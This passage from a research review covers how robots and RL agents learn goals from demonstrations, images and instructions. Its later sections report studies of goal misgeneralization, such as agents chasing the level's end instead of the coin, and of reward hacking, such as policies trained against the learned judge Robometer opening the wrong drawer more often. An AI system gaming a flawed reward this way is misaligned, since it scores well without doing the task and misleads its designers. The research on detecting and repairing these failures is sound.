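where the sum covers every option c′ in C. r(ψ(c)) is the average reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks good options. The robot then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(r|c) ∝ P(c|r) × P(r)

If the person supplies a photograph and a sentence, and each choice depends only on r, the robot can multiply the two probabilities. (Real users probably choose their words with the photograph in mind, so this is an approximation.)

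Suppose the user wants one of the cabinet's three drawers open, and each is equally likely at first. A success photograph shows the top and middle drawers open and the bottom one shut. This rules out the bottom drawer and leaves the other two at 50 per cent each. The user then says "open a lower drawer", which could mean the middle or the bottom one. Assume the only other instruction the user could have given was "open an upper drawer", that opening the right drawer is worth 1 point and any other 0, and that β is 10.

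| Drawer the user wants | Average reward, "upper" | Average reward, "lower" | Chance of saying "lower" | Belief after photograph | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7% | 50% | 1.3% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 98.7% |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |

Neither specification alone identifies the middle drawer, but together they leave little doubt that it is the intended one. Given only the sentence, the bottom drawer would be about twice as likely as the middle one, because someone who wanted the middle drawer could just as well have said "upper".

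The result also depends on what else the user could have said. If the robot assumes that "open the middle drawer" was a third option, it will expect someone who wanted the middle drawer to have almost certainly said that. Their chance of saying "lower" falls to about 0.7 per cent, the same as for someone who wanted the top drawer. The robot is back to 50 per cent for each of those drawers, although the photograph and the sentence haven't changed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may guess an implicit set of options wrongly and so learn a worse reward.

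A robot can also fill gaps in an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to, so the robot can infer that it should go somewhere.

### Robots that receive both

*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (Yu and Mooney, 2022) tests the combination on a simulated robot arm. The system, DeL-TaCo, has to put one of three objects into one of two containers. If a demonstration shows a cup going into a red container at the front left, the robot can't tell whether the user means the red container, the front one or the left one. The instruction specifies which. If the instruction describes the object in words the robot has never encountered, the demonstration shows what they refer to.

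The policy trained on some of 300 such tasks. For each new task, it received one instruction, one demonstration or both. The table shows its success rates.

| Test | Instruction only | Demonstration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instruction; new objects, colours and shapes | 17.1% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| Clear instruction; new colours and shapes | 25.4% | 20.0% | 31.6% |
| Instruction unclear about the object | 18.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% |

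The demonstration was unclear about the container in all three tests. In the third, the scene also contained two identical objects, and the instruction didn't specify which to move. Yu and Mooney never paired an unclear instruction with a fully clear demonstration, so their results don't show how much a clear demonstration helps when the instruction is unclear.

Using both examples and instructions beat the better of the two alone by 5.0, 6.2 and 3.0 percentage points. The differences between training runs were about as large, so the smallest gain in particular may be due to chance. All the success rates are also low. For comparison, a robot that moved a random object into a random container without dropping it would succeed 16.7 per cent of the time.

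The saving in effort is more impressive. In the first test, the policy that used only demonstrations needed 50 more for each new task to match the policy that also received a sentence, or about 5,000 more across the 102 test tasks.

DeL-TaCo trains its policy to imitate complete demonstrated movements rather than giving it only outcomes. But when the main version used a demonstration to identify a new task, it received only the first and last frames. These are close to photographs taken before and after the task, so the results give some reason to expect that adding a sentence to success examples would help too.

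Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use each source to clarify the other. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a person, a table and a laptop. The user guides the arm along a curved path and says "Stay away", without specifying from what. The method then has three steps:

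1. A language model compares the user's path with the shortest one and completes the instruction, for example as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. A second language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Here these are the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand.
3. The reward function trains on the demonstrations, with a penalty if its output changes when random noise alters a number that doesn't matter.

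The penalty for each state s is

Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise added to number j. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but it worked poorly with the language model's choices, probably because any mistake removed useful information for good.

With clear instructions, a comparison method that used the instruction only as an input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. When the instructions were vague, the language model GPT-5 completed them correctly 76.4 per cent of the time. With the completed instructions, 70.5 per cent of the numbers that a second model, GPT-4o, marked as relevant were relevant, up from 53.1 per cent with the vague ones. However, GPT-4o missed slightly more of the relevant numbers, 11.8 per cent compared with 9.0 per cent.

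Hwang and colleagues tested vague instructions on only six simple preferences, each about one object. They also trained the reward function on the most accurate of five rounds of completed instructions, so an ordinary user might see worse results. The method also requires a record of the arm's path. A photograph of the delivered mug would look the same whether or not the arm had avoided the laptop, so it couldn't be used to complete the instruction "Stay away". This fits the view of Yao and colleagues that images are best for specifying an arrangement of objects, videos for motion, and language for constraints and preferences.

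### Choosing informative examples

In the drawer example, the user could have avoided the confusion by closing the top drawer before taking the photograph. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, 2025) studied how well people make such choices. Participants had to teach three short bead patterns by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all three.

Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 are the two colours. The necklaces 0001100011 and 0000000111 both contain all three, but the first also fits 46 wrong sets of patterns, while the second fits only 13. A learner guessing at random among the sets that fit would be right one time in 47 with the first necklace and one time in 14 with the second.

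The model of a good teacher in this study builds on a simple relationship:

P(teacher shows d | goal h) ∝ P(learner infers h | d)^α

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours examples that lead to the right conclusion. The learner, in turn, interprets the example as the choice of such a teacher. This differs from the size principle, which assumes that examples are a random sample. In an experiment with 151 teachers, the model predicted their necklaces better than random sampling did, and people chose simpler necklaces than chance would produce. In a second experiment, with 295 participants, learners did better with simpler necklaces and best of all with those made by people. Human teachers may also have expected learners to read from left to right, which the model didn't include.

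People also act differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people move around a grid of coloured tiles, either just to complete the task or to show somebody else how it worked. Those demonstrating the task visited a greater variety of safe tiles and returned to earlier positions 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A robot that assumed the demonstration was simply the best way to do the task might conclude that the detours were part of the goal. But not all teachers adapt this way. In the second show-or-tell study, 75 per cent of demonstrations in the experiment with hidden features simply earned the highest possible score.

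*Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested careful teaching and interpretation with two programs. A simulated robot had to put together two of three blocks, which were plain red, plain blue and striped blue. The teacher could mention only one feature of each block. "Put blue next to plain" fits all three possible pairs, while "Put red next to striped" fits only one.

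A careful teacher used only the eight of 14 instructions that fitted exactly one pair. Before acting, the learner stated its interpretation in different words, and the teacher confirmed or rejected it. After a rejection, an adaptive learner became less likely to connect the teacher's words with that pair. Careful teaching and adaptive learning each sped up training, and combining them was fastest. The adaptive learner could also learn a teacher's habits, such as always referring to blocks by colour.

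### Asking the right question

A learner can also ask for the information it lacks. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a language model consider possible solutions to a task, then ask the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. After the photograph of the two open drawers, asking "Is it the top one?" would resolve the ambiguity, but asking "Is it the bottom one?" would not help. Their method worked better than having the model reason only about which question to ask.

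Jeon and colleagues use the same measure to choose what kind of information to request. In their tests, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little about the goal. Later, it learned more by asking the person to choose the better of two behaviours it showed them. A robot could also take into account how much of the person's time each request would need. It might then ask for a sentence instead of another 50 demonstrations, though it still can't ask about a goal it hasn't considered.

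## Why do agents learn the wrong goal from a specification that was right in training?

The robot that trained on cabinets with a brass handle on the middle drawer can learn to open whichever drawer has the brass handle, even though its reward formula correctly rewards opening the middle drawer of every cabinet. Training never included a cabinet with the brass handle on a different drawer. The same problem can occur when goal images or instructions specify the objective.

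### How a cue takes the place of the goal

Training changes a network only in response to its scores or, if it learns by imitation, to the recorded actions it has to match. When "middle" and "brass" predict these equally well, the training signal doesn't favour the correct one. Which one the network learns then depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some things more easily than others.

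*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure and described when to expect it. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn a general skill, since an agent that has only memorised a series of movements will fail clumsily anywhere new. There must also be a *proxy*, a cue that accompanies the reward in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but that doesn't guarantee the failure. The agent is more likely to pursue the proxy instead of the goal if the proxy's features are simpler than the goal's, or if the agent comes across the proxy more often.

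An agent can learn to treat a useful step as a goal. In one game, researchers rewarded an agent for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

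To separate an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely lost, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that it takes in a new environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) × p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) × p(d)

The first sum covers possible goals R, and p(τ|R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take path τ. The second covers fixed rules d for choosing actions, with no goal behind them. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward but pursuing a goal explains its path better than following a fixed rule. In a small maze, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was more than 99.9 per cent for a path to the place where the goal used to be. It was 7 per cent for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, so it isn't practical for a real kitchen.

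The low reward is essential because it rules out cases where the specification is at fault, such as when a flawed judge gives full reward for picking up the wrong object.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

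They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomising 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. With the 2 per cent training set, an agent that ignored every randomly placed coin would lose at most 0.2 of a possible 10 points per level on average. So a small loss of reward can be enough to correct the goal, provided that the coin is away from the end in some training levels.

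Other kinds of variety in training didn't help. CoinRun already generated new obstacles and layouts for each level, which taught the agent to cope with obstacles but not to look for the coin. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner during training. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner itself.

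In another maze, with no positional cue, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and a reward for reaching yellow lines is consistent with either goal.

The CoinRun agent's policy and critic networks learned different proxies. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave much higher values near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To test the policy, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Correcting the critic alone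 might therefore not correct the agent's behaviour.

### Goal images and the scenery in them

A goal image contains proxies for the target because it also shows the target's surroundings. ROCKET-2, a policy for the video game Minecraft, receives a picture with the target object marked, along with the type of interaction, such as mining. During training, the picture comes from the same recording that the policy is imitating, much as in hindsight relabelling. The agent can therefore succeed either by finding the marked object or by moving until its view looks like the picture.

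In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) separated the two by photographing a diamond ore from far away. ROCKET-2 located the ore correctly and walked towards it, then backed away and stopped where its view matched the photograph. The table gives success rates for ROCKET-2, after further training on the researchers' own demonstrations, and for their new policy, Attacca. Each figure covers 100 episodes.

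| Where the goal image came from | ROCKET-2 | Attacca |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, close to the target | 75% | 89% |
| Same world, far from the target | 24% | 89% |
| A different world | 30% | 81% |

Backing away would be correct if the photograph were the whole specification, since the agent would have reached the state it shows. It is a failure because the user also marked the ore and asked for it to be mined. A mobile robot could fail in the same way if its user photographed an open drawer from across the kitchen to show it the goal.

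Attacca trains on the same demonstrations and starts from the same network. But each goal image shows the same kind of object in a different world, so the scenery never matches and the agent has to look for the object. In another test with four goal images, each with a different background, ROCKET-2 succeeded in 8 to 28 per cent of episodes and Attacca in 68 to 96 per cent.

The new images may account for only part of the difference, because Attacca also learns to outline the target in its current view and to recognise whether it is searching, approaching or interacting. Seo and Yoon tested a version that learned to outline the target but used neither that outline nor the current phase when choosing actions. On three long tasks, this version succeeded in 50, 12 and 18 per cent of episodes, compared with 8, 6 and 4 per cent for ROCKET-2. So either the images or the outlining practice made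 a substantial difference, but the experiments don't separate the two.

Other studies show that mismatched goal images make robots fail, but not that the robots pursue a wrong goal. In *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025), a simulated arm received goal images of a desk with drawers, switches and a cabinet. The goal-image policy was nearly perfect when the images came from successful attempts, but it succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time when only the target part was set correctly and everything else in the images, including the arm, was randomised. *DynaGuide* reports how often the arm did the right thing, not what it did instead, so many of these failures could be erratic behaviour rather than pursuit of a wrong goal.

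Their own method steers a separately trained policy with a model that predicts the encoding ẑ of the future image. For several goal images g₁, g₂ and so on, it favours actions that raise

log Σ exp(−‖φ(gᵢ) − ẑ‖² / σ)

where φ(gᵢ) is the encoding of image gᵢ and σ determines how quickly a mismatch reduces an image's influence. With the randomised pictures, this was on average 5.4 times as successful as the goal-image policy. Part of the reason may be that errors in individual comparisons tend to cancel out. The pictures act as a set of success examples in which only the target part stays the same. But with clean pictures, the ordinary goal-image policy did better than DynaGuide, which averaged 70 per cent.

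Clutter can also cause mismatches. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared a policy given a goal image with one given the type of push and two points marked on the camera image. With three to six objects on the table, the goal-image policy succeeded in 30 to 40 per cent of trials and the marked-point policy in 50 to 70 per cent. A person had to do the task first to make each goal image, and could easily nudge a neighbouring object by accident. The researchers suspect that the goal-image policy was too sensitive to these shifts, but they didn't test this. Each setting had only ten trials, so some of the gaps are just one or two successes.

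There is less evidence about misgeneralization from sets of success examples. Recursive classification, which learns future success directly from examples, handled a red object whose size kept changing, so it was at least not tied to one exact outcome. But if every example shows an open drawer with a brass handle, a success classifier could learn to detect either the open drawer or the brass handle, just as any other learner could.

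### When the scene gives the task away

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Like the small policy tested on LIBERO, it may hardly need the instruction if each scene goes with only one task. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same type of model trained and tested with instructions.

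Information theory explains why training on these scenes teaches so little about language:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains once the robot has seen the scene v. I(ℓ; a | v) is the information the instruction adds about the demonstrated action a, beyond what the scene provides. If people in front of a cabinet ask for each of its three drawers equally often, H(ℓ | v) is about 1.6 bits. If they always ask for the middle drawer, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so the instruction can't add any information about the action.

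These success rates show that the policy could succeed without instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Lian and colleagues also confirmed that success on LIBERO-Goal's shared scene collapsed without instructions, from 97.4 to 9.8 per cent. In another test, they trained policies on varied recordings of real robots and ran them in a simulator that looked quite different. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time.

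### When a word recalls a movement

A policy that does respond to words can still learn the wrong meaning for them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this by asking robots to pick up one of two objects, identified by either position or colour. The models had seen all the objects and positions in training, but the combinations of object, position and instruction were new. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

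| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6's score of 5 per cent is more revealing than a score near 50 would be, because a model can be wrong that often only if it reliably distinguishes the two instructions. In training, the word "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the model still moved down when the test put the red object on top. Being-H0.5 instead tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, and scored 95 per cent for "red" largely because the red object was on top. π₀.₅ often stopped moving early, perhaps because the word and the image prompted opposite movements.

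The order of steps can become a proxy too. In another task, the models trained on packing a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to reach for the burger first. They had also learned to move on to the fries when one burger remained, so they skipped packing the burger if an episode began with only one on the tray.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined what a policy does when it fails. They changed familiar LIBERO tasks, for example by naming a different object or swapping two objects' positions, and labelled 381 attempts by the policy π₀.₅. The robot did what the changed task required, or came close, in 27 per cent of them. In 69 per cent it carried out the original task, another task from training or a mixture, and only 4 per cent had no coherent pattern, so most of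 the failures were competent performances of the wrong task.

When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so the robot wasn't replaying fixed movements either. But when they swapped the target with another object and shifted both, the arm followed the object that had taken the target's old place in all nine attempts. The robot had used the instruction to select a familiar task, and the camera only to carry it out.

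To check that this choice happens inside the network, Chen and colleagues replaced π₀.₅'s internal record of the image and instruction with one from a different task, without changing the actual scene or instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of the 200 attempts without the replacement. It never completed the other task, probably because the replacement also cut the network off from live images.

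Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found both kinds of failure across six models. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object, three models went where the scene's original task required. The other three, including π₀.₅, mostly went where the requested object had been in training.

When an object had been moved, its name still directed the attention of the robot model π₀.₅ to the new position in the image, but the arm usually went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues traced this to two routes from the instruction to the action. One goes through the image, linking the object's name to its current position, while the other goes directly from the words to the movement. Under a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the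 original scenes, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route. Testing only in those scenes would not have revealed the conflict, because both routes lead to the same place there.

### Training on cases that separate the goals

All these failures suggest including training cases where the cue and the goal don't coincide. For the drawer robot, this means putting the brass handle on the top drawer in some cabinets. Adding more of the original cabinets won't be enough. Chen and colleagues trained with anywhere from a quarter to all of the original demonstrations, and success on tasks that required a different action stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar ones.

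They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement, mostly by mirroring the scene and the robot's path. They put each original demonstration in the same training update as its mirrored version. With both changes, π₀.₅'s average success after two objects swapped places rose from 36 to 59 per cent. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40, with 400 demonstrations in each case.

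Their first attempt, however, cut success on the original tasks from 94 to 24 per cent. They had mirrored some scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in roughly the same parts of the image. Apparently the policy couldn't distinguish scenes that called for one movement from scenes that called for the other. A useful case has to make the old cue fail and also show the robot what to do instead.

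Someone also has to notice which cue to separate from the goal, and a large training set may contain only a few cases that separate them. One response is to train on *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose one CoinRun level in a thousand has the coin away from the end. An agent that ignores stray coins loses only 0.01 points per level on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret in that one level can be the full 10 points. Training to minimize the largest regret, known as *minimax regret*, therefore concentrates on these levels.

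*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can come close to the highest average return and still have a misgeneralized goal, but that this can't happen if it comes close to minimax regret. In grid-world experiments, practical regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the minimax policy. These methods can only find levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one if the level generator can produce them. If it can't put brass handles on top drawers, the robot's regret looks low on every level even if it has learned the wrong goal.

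A language model might help identify the missing cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a language model analyzes an agent's policy during training and suggests situations where it might fail. The agent acts in those situations, and the language model's preferences between its attempts are used to train a new reward model. This improved goal generalization in a maze. But the method replaces a hand-written reward with a learned one, which brings back the risk that the reward itself is wrong.

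*Concept extrapolation* aims to avoid the need for new rewards. The agent works out several goals that fit its training data and detects when they disagree in a new situation. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that this worked on the game with the moved coin, without any reward information from the new levels. The result is encouraging, though this case had two fairly obvious candidate goals. Detecting a disagreement also doesn't show which goal the designer meant, so the agent still needs an assumption, a cautious policy that respects both goals, or a person to ask.

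Two of the instruction studies changed the learning or control method instead of the data. Lian and colleagues train a second version of the policy that receives only the image, and favour actions that make the instruction easier to guess than it would be from the image alone. This raised success from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent in the unfamiliar simulator, but they still consider collecting ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution. Zhang and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged. At each step, they calculate how much the image route and the direct route each change the planned movement, then strengthen the first effect and subtract the second. When the target had moved, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, though the robot still failed in most attempts.

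### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Designers can't test every pair of cues, so it would help to predict which cue an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one goal and others on one goal and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen in training, and recorded which object it went to.

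The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave every object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted, for 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. This figure measures how orderly the preferences are, not how well they can be predicted from the training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. So networks don't seem to have a general preference for either, even in simple mazes.

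Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises these values until the goal object's total reaches a fixed target, and features the network learns easily get most of the increase.

Suppose the target value is 10 and shapes take four fifths of any increase (both numbers are invented). An agent trained on a red cross will value "cross" at 8 and "red" at 2. If it then trains on a blue cross, the object starts at 8 and needs only 2 more, so "cross" rises to 9.6 and "blue" gets 0.4. The agent then values the red cross at 11.6 and the blue cross at 10, so it still prefers the red one, even though its latest training rewarded only the blue. For the same reason, retraining the drawer robot on cabinets with plain handles wouldn't necessarily remove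 its preference for brass.

The full model uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the predictions depend mostly on which goals the agent trained on. The study used one type of network, one kind of maze and one training run per agent. It also began with a short list of features, whereas a kitchen has too many to list.

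### Can the three forms be ranked?

None of these studies trains agents on the same task with a reward, example outcomes and an instruction, then makes the same cue unreliable for all three. Their failure rates come from different games, robots and tests, so they can't show which form is safest. For example, ROCKET-2's 8 per cent with some goal images and GR00T-N1.6's 5 per cent with colour words don't show whether images are better than words.

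Seo and Yoon's Minecraft tests come closest to a direct comparison of text and image goals. The tests included a text-based policy, JARVIS-VLA, trained on the same demonstrations as ROCKET-2. Given goal images from other worlds, ROCKET-2 completed more tasks, but the share of interactions that involved the right kind of object was similar: 73 per cent with text and 74 per cent with images for mining, 47 and 56 for hunting, and 52 and 57 for placing blocks. The two policies also started from different networks, so even these small differences may have little to do with the form of the goal.

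For now, there is better evidence for choosing training cases carefully than for choosing one form of specification over another. Moving the coin in a few levels, taking goal pictures from other worlds and pairing one instruction with several layouts all break the link between a cue and the goal, and each was accompanied by a large improvement. The form does affect which cues a designer should check first. For a photograph, these are the background, the camera position and the robot's own pose. For an instruction, they are the scenes and movements that always accompanied particular words. A reward function doesn't narrow the search in this way, because any feature of the training environment could have coincided with the reward.

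## How do agents exploit flaws in each kind of specification?

The robot that follows the brass handle gets no reward for opening the top drawer, because its reward formula is correct. If the specification gave a high score for opening the top drawer, training would make the mistake more common. Researchers also call this kind of exploitation *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. In a well-known example OpenAI published in 2016, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

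The agent doesn't have to understand the flaw. Training only has to come across some high-scoring mistakes and make them more frequent.

### How training amplifies a scoring error

Designers often start from a policy that already works some of the time and add a penalty for moving too far from its initial behaviour. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective produces each possible attempt with probability

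p_new = p_old × exp(r / β) / Z

where r is the attempt's reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 17 per cent of its attempts, opens the wrong one in 14 per cent and achieves nothing in the rest. A learned judge assigns a score of 0.7 to opening any drawer and 0.2 to achieving nothing, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share × exp | Share after |
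|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.57 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 45% |

Success nearly doubles, and so does the rate of opening the wrong drawer. Under gentle optimisation (a large β), an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for all attempts, which is 0.355 here. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one, because the many attempts that achieve nothing lower the overall average.

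If the wrong drawer does score slightly higher, say 0.75, the result depends on how strongly training optimises the score. With β at 0.1, success rises to 42 per cent. With β at 0.02, it falls to 9 per cent and the robot opens the wrong drawer 91 per cent of the time. A designer who tried only the first setting would only see success improve.

### A judge that rewards the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested this in *CriticHack* with the instruction "open the middle drawer" and a learned judge, so their results concern instructions scored by a model. The main judge was Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight frames of video. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer didn't reach the 54-millimetre threshold and the upper drawer, which started partly open, moved out more than 20 millimetres further. The researchers took these measurements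 from the simulator, so the judge's mistakes couldn't affect them.

The researchers trained five copies of a policy against Robometer and five against the simulator's signal of whether the task was complete. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training against the simulator's signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. They then ran policies trained in the simulator on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

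| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The difference from the true signal was 14.2 percentage points there, with an uncertainty of about 10 points either way. (The last row shows a repair described below.)

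The fault also appeared with the larger RoboReward judge. Training against it raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Liang and colleagues saw the smaller RoboReward judge reward a robot for picking up the wrong object. Because the judge's output also determined when a practice attempt ended, this mistake ended attempts too early. Robometer's own training recipe likewise ends an attempt when Robometer's estimate of success exceeds 0.6. In a set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that the estimate exceeded this threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes.

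They also compared individual attempts before and after training, using a second initial policy. Across five training runs, 302 attempts that had achieved nothing became successes and another 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. The formula predicts this pattern when most attempts score low, but it only approximates this kind of training, which can also produce new behaviour.

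### Why the usual checks missed it

Before using a learned judge, a designer would probably check that it gives successes higher scores than failures. Robometer passes this check. If one success and one failure are picked at random from the initial policy's attempts, the success has the higher score 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure is a wrong-object failure, the figure is 54 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. For other failures it is 91 per cent, and these made up 83 per cent of all the failures, so the average looks good:

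0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle drawer. It apparently detected that a drawer had opened but did not match the word "middle" to the right one.

The second check is whether success rises during training, which it did. Neither check counts wrong-drawer openings separately, so a designer could release a robot that passes both but opens the wrong drawer more often than before.

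Some evidence supports testing a judge's overall accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks, using versions of a judge with different average errors, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the judge's accuracy and the robot's eventual success. This result is compatible with that of the drawer experiment, where success also rose. Better judges may lead to more successes on average, but success was the only outcome Lee and colleagues compared.

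Average error has a more general weakness as a test, because it depends on how common each situation is in the test data, and training changes how often the robot reaches each one. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it gives full marks to one worthless state, which appears once in 10,000 test examples. Its average error is 0.0001, but a robot that learns to reach that state every time will earn the maximum reward without ever doing the task. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows that low error in training does not guarantee low *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return.

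Models that predict the future have a similar problem. LeWorldModel plans towards goal images. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained without the part of the objective that keeps the encodings of different scenes distinct. The encodings became nearly identical, which made them easy to predict. Prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, but the success rate fell on every task.

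### Predicting the failure and repairing the judge

The formula can also give a warning before training. Luo and colleagues tried this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack replaced a right one. The relevant comparison was therefore between the judge's average scores for wrong and right stacks.

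Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position, regardless of which cube it was. With a nearly red decoy there, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and right ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common. Their share rose from 20 to 69 per cent. When the two cubes swapped places, the same bias favoured the right cube and, as predicted, wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero. They also fell to zero in a third arrangement, which sometimes used a blue decoy. Success reached 88 per cent in the second arrangement and 84 per cent in the third. A designer who tested only the second arrangement would have seen no reason to distrust Robometer.

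The prediction was correct in all nine sets of experiments, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to label the wrong-object failures among those attempts, so they must know what kind of mistake to look for, and if the initial policy never makes that mistake, there are no failures to score.

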